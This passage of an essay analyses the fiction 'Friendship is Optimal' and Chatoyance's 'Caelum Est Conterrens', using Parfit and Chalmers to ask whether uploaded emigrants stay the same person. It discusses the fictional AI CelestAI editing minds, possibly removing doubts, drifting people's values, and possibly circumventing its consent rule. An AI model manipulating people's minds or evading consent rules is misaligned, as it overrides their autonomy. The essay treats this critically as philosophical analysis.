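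A person who asks to die must also make their case to CelestAI, the most persuasive being in the world, who can offer to alter whatever is making them unhappy. Very few emigrants seem to tire of living, even after hundreds of millions of years, partly because they can have her remove their boredom. The small number of deaths is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have chosen to die if she had granted their first request.

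### Whether this is a good place to end up

*MLP* reports that readers split evenly between seeing the story as a utopia and as a dystopia, which suggests that its message isn't plain. According to TV Tropes, some readers took it for wish-fulfilment until someone explained that it was meant as cosmic horror. Others needed little explanation. One reader of the opening chapters of Chatoyance's story, in which CelestAI at one point tells a player to go to bed, commented that they were frightened and had "no idea why".

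A commenter under Ramiro P.'s dialogue would choose the novella's world over the present one, because it preserves much of what people value and many of its inhabitants seem satisfied. The commenter didn't think it was the best possible world, though, and suggested dropping the words "utopia" and "dystopia". Ramiro P. still thought it was a bad ending, but added that people were lucky it wasn't worse, given what CelestAI can do. In the thread about paperclips, jbash could also "live with CelestAI" and wasn't sure the most likely outcome of real AI would be as good. Young concluded that humanity had been absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who experiments with building gods.

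Much of this praise depends on what Equestria is compared with. It is better than death, poverty or an AI that would freeze everyone's face in a smile, though a reader can accept this and still find it horrifying. It is much worse than what an AI as capable as CelestAI might have offered if Hanna had left out the ponies and thought harder about consent. Lars could then have had his beer and his women without a month of misery first, and without anyone changing his tastes.

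A reader who would choose Equestria over the present world is also imagining life as an emigrant. CelestAI doesn't need the consent of the species she uses as raw material.

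## How much can an emigrant change and still be the same person?

Even if the optimists are right that a perfect copy of a person's mind would be that person, an emigrant might not survive, because CelestAI edits the minds she copies. Chatoyance describes the editing step by step in *Her First Breath*, the tenth chapter of "Caelum Est Conterrens" ("Heaven is terrifying"). The details belong to that story, not to Iceman's. Commenting on its opening chapters, Iceman didn't mind if CelestAI sounded different there, provided that she followed her programming to its logical conclusion.

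The emigrant is Síofra Aisling, a forty-six-year-old woman in Berlin who hates her job. Billions of tiny tubes fill her skull. Finer wires grow from their tips along the branches of her neurons and record each synapse (a junction between neurons) they reach. The tubes carry away the dead tissue. After ten hours, her skull contains a metal sculpture of her brain. CelestAI freezes the body, shatters it to powder, recovers the metal and sells the rest as compost.

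Síofra's upload is close to the gradual replacement that Chalmers thinks a person could survive. Over a period of hours, wires replace her brain cells and copy their form and function. But she sleeps through it, and the metal brain never wakes up. The pony who does wake, Lavender Rhapsody, runs on machinery deep underground, and by then CelestAI has thrown away most of the recording.

### What CelestAI keeps of Síofra

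To save memory, CelestAI discards the part of the recording that all humans share. She replaces it with a single improved version of the basic human mind, without its flaws and evolutionary dead ends. She then runs whatever made Síofra different from other people on top of that version.

A believer in the pattern view can accept CelestAI keeping one shared copy of the machinery for balance, just as a library can keep one copy of a dictionary that a thousand people own and lose nothing. But the shared base isn't the one Síofra had, because CelestAI has corrected it, and people's peculiarities are often ways of coping with faults that everyone has. If a woman writes lists because human memory is poor, CelestAI could preserve the habit exactly, give her a better memory, and still produce someone who behaves differently. Chatoyance doesn't specify which faults CelestAI removes. If they include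 jealousy or procrastination, Síofra's friends might notice the change. Keeping only what distinguished her also assumes that the rest was never really hers, but her fear of falling was her own even though everyone has that fear.

The repairs mostly seem harmless, since a surgeon who restored a patient's sense of smell would not have replaced the patient. Síofra lost half her sense of smell as a child when she hit her head in a bicycle crash. CelestAI restores it, along with the taste that adults lose as they age, and Lavender's first lunch and dinner are the most intense experiences of her life. CelestAI tells her that food was much like this when she was small.

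Síofra also suffered many tiny strokes over the years, and CelestAI fills in the missing sections. She can rebuild a sense of smell because she knows how brains generally process smells. But suppose a stroke had destroyed Síofra's only memory of her grandmother's kitchen. The scan couldn't contain that memory, and general knowledge of brains wouldn't reveal the kitchen's colour. CelestAI could leave a gap or make something up. Chatoyance writes that the finished pattern is "healed and patched and made whole", which allows for invention, and Lavender would have no way to tell an invented kitchen from a real one.

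Each of these edits is small compared with what stays the same, but CelestAI could keep making them until nothing of Síofra was left. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a surgeon with a row of switches that each replace a few of a patient's memories and traits with Napoleon's. Flipping one switch plainly doesn't kill the patient. After the surgeon has flipped them all, the person on the table remembers Napoleon's campaigns and nothing of the patient's life, yet no single switch seems to have killed the patient.

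Chalmers's argument for gradual uploading also relies on steps too small to kill anyone. But his silicon parts leave the patient's mind as it was, while every switch changes it, so one can accept gradual uploading without accepting that the patient survives as Napoleon. Parfit concluded from cases like this that the question "Is it still the same person?" sometimes has no answer, even for someone who knows everything that has happened. Lavender seems to be near the beginning of the row of switches. She has Síofra's memories and much the same worries, although Chatoyance writes that CelestAI "optimized" her, which could mean many switches.

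### Lavender checks her memories

At the end of her first day, Lavender asks CelestAI whether she is still herself. CelestAI asks for her name, then for the name she used before she was a pony. Lavender gives both, adds her former age and her opinion of her colleagues, and says, slightly annoyed, that she has been checking herself all day and remembers everything but the last few moments. CelestAI tells her she has answered her own question.

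The scene is charming, but it is a poor argument, because a newly built stranger with Síofra's memories would have passed the same test. CelestAI also assumes the answer when she asks whether Lavender remembers her "own life", because Lavender wanted to know whether that life was her own.

Parfit avoided this circle by using the concept of quasi-memory. A person has a quasi-memory of an experience if they seem to remember it, someone had it, and it caused the apparent memory in the right way. The definition leaves open who had the experience. Lavender has many quasi-memories of Síofra's life, but a copy who was someone else would have them too.

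Lavender decides that she isn't a copy, a "P-Zombie" or a "Chinese Room". A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that acts like a person but experiences nothing, and the Chinese room is a thought experiment about giving sensible answers without understanding them. Lavender can reasonably dismiss both because she has spent the evening enjoying cider and following the conversation, but this doesn't show that she isn't a copy, since a copy could do the same.

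If the scan had gone badly wrong, she might have been unable to remember where she worked, and checking her memories would have revealed that. The check would be much less likely to reveal a lost memory that left no obvious gap, because she has only her other memories to compare with.

Lavender also feels certain, but CelestAI has already given her a reason to distrust that feeling. When Lavender was amazed that her hooves felt so natural, CelestAI explained that feeling alien in her new form wouldn't support her values, so CelestAI "took care of all such issues" before waking her. A sense of being someone else sounds like one of those issues. CelestAI may have left Lavender's beliefs about her identity alone, but Lavender would feel just as certain that evening if CelestAI had removed a doubt that morning.

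By bedtime, Lavender is ashamed of making such a fuss about emigrating. She knows that CelestAI reads her every thought, and she finds this oddly unthreatening. Readers of Chatoyance's opening chapters were more suspicious. One found it disturbing that the game pronounced Síofra's name correctly straight away, and another guessed from the title picture that she would come to regret her decision. One lovely day with friends might be enough to win over a nervous person, but so might an edit to her mind, and Lavender can't tell which it was.

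### The minutes before the scan

Lavender can hardly remember the end of her human life as Síofra. Her last clear memory is of walking past the plastic Pinkie Pie outside the Equestria Experience center, and she wonders whether she was brave. CelestAI explains that Síofra's brain had no time to store the last few minutes. CelestAI wasn't yet connected to Síofra's mind, so she can't report her thoughts, only what she observed. Síofra sat still, lay back, took some deep breaths and asked in a clear voice to emigrate. Her heart was beating fast, but she didn't clutch the arms of the chair, as some people do.

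Losing a few minutes of memory doesn't usually make anyone a different person. People lose more than that to sedatives and blows to the head. The gap is also far shorter than the week of memories missing from B's copy in Ramiro P.'s dialogue.

The missing minutes include Síofra's consent, though. Lavender doesn't remember agreeing to emigrate, and her only witness is CelestAI, who needed her to agree. Nothing in the chapter suggests that CelestAI is lying, and her programming should have stopped her from scanning anyone who hadn't said yes. But if CelestAI had found a way around the consent rule, her victim would wake with the same memory gap and could hear the same flattering story about her own bravery.

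### A hundred million years of small changes

Emigrants have time to change far more than CelestAI changes them at the start. In Iceman's novella, some live for hundreds of millions of years, and they can ask her to remove their boredom.

Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity, two relations that rarely diverge much in ordinary lives. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief. He calls it strong when there are at least half as many direct links as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is a chain of strong connectedness from each day to the next, so it can join an earlier and a later person who have no direct links.

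Suppose Light Sparks keeps 99% of his direct links from each year to the next and loses the others at random. Nobody who met him twice in a decade would doubt that he was the same pony. But after 69 years he would have fewer than half of his original links to David, and after a thousand years about one in 23,000. The chain of links from one year to the next would still remain unbroken for as long as he lived.

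People tend to remember what matters to them, such as a parent's face or a first love, for decades, and CelestAI could presumably keep David's memories perfectly fresh if Light Sparks valued them. According to TV Tropes, she has a copy of all human art, so storage is unlikely to be the problem. But even perfect memories of David's life would become a tiny part of Light Sparks's memory. If David emigrated at twenty-five, his human life would be the same fraction of a hundred-million-year life as about ten minutes is of eighty years.

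Light Sparks might also need to change to keep enjoying himself. He loves magical puzzles, and after a million years he may have run out of ones that suit a mind like David's. If CelestAI made him cleverer, he could move on to harder puzzles, but if he kept asking for this, David would eventually seem like a toddler to him. If she removed his boredom instead, he could solve the same puzzle ten million times and enjoy it just as much each time. He would stay closer to who David was, though David might have found this future more frightening.

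Some emigrants in Chatoyance's story make a more drastic choice. When Lavender asks whether any foals she has might be other immigrants, CelestAI assures her that hers will be entirely new beings, but says that some humans have chosen to be born in Equestria, "in all manner of variation", because unhappy childhoods had ruined their lives. An emigrant who grows up again with her adult memories intact is still closely connected to the person she was. If she starts with a newborn's mind and no memories, the chain is broken too, and it is hard to see how *she* gets the childhood she wanted. She seems instead to give up her place to a foal who will have one.

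Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than the chain. If he was right, CelestAI is offering David a long life rather than immortality. He might remain recognizably himself for centuries, and would then be followed by a series of successors who each closely resemble the one before. That would still be an excellent offer for a person with terminal cancer. Someone who thinks the chain is enough can say that David is still alive after a hundred million years and has simply grown up, as the girl in the school photograph did. But they must accept that David could become a creature with none of his present memories, aims or tastes, and that he should look forward to its pleasures as he would to his own pleasures next week.

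Consent can drift in the same way. CelestAI needs the agreement of the mind as it is just before each alteration, and every version of Light Sparks might have good reasons for agreeing to become the next. But CelestAI never asks David to agree to all the changes together. After only a month, Lars asked for a change that he would have refused on the day he emigrated.

Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who intends to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, but fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older. He signs a document giving the land away, which can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he no longer exists. An emigrant could ask CelestAI for a similar promise. But the nobleman's wife might stay loyal to the young man because she loved him,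 while CelestAI exists to satisfy values, and after long enough nobody would hold the values David had when he emigrated.

### Whether emigrants become part of CelestAI

The essay on ways the future might go wrong counts created ponies as full people, but it also describes the emigrant, much more bleakly, as "a wisp in the mind of God". On this reading, the friends CelestAI makes for emigrants help them forget that everyone and everything they meet is CelestAI in disguise.

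Chatoyance's chapter supports much of this. In it, "Equestria was Celestia", a single machine spreading through the rock beneath Europe with every emigrant inside it. CelestAI designed the base on which all their minds run. She also follows their thoughts constantly, and can answer Lavender before Lavender speaks. In Iceman's story, CelestAI reminds people that she only looks like a pony and doesn't think like one, as TV Tropes notes. She also really was Butterscotch while David was falling in love.

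CelestAI gives Butterscotch a separate mind once David arrives, which would be odd if Butterscotch were only CelestAI in disguise. If created ponies are full people, an emigrant who talks to one is talking to someone other than CelestAI. A mind can also run inside CelestAI without being one of her thoughts. She has to ask before she alters an emigrant, which she wouldn't need to do if the emigrant's mind were part of her own.

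Lavender notices a smaller sign that she and CelestAI are separate when CelestAI asks her at bedtime what is troubling her. CelestAI must already know, and Lavender wonders whether asking aloud is just another way to satisfy values. The question might be good manners towards another person or part of a performance.

The "wisp" reading fits old emigrants better than new ones. On Lavender's first night, her memories of Berlin and her doubts about her own courage still come from forty-six years that CelestAI did little to shape. After a hundred million years, almost everything in an emigrant's mind would come from the world CelestAI designed, the friends she created and the changes she offered. Such a pony could still disagree with CelestAI, but it would be hard to trace the disagreement to anything other than CelestAI's influence.
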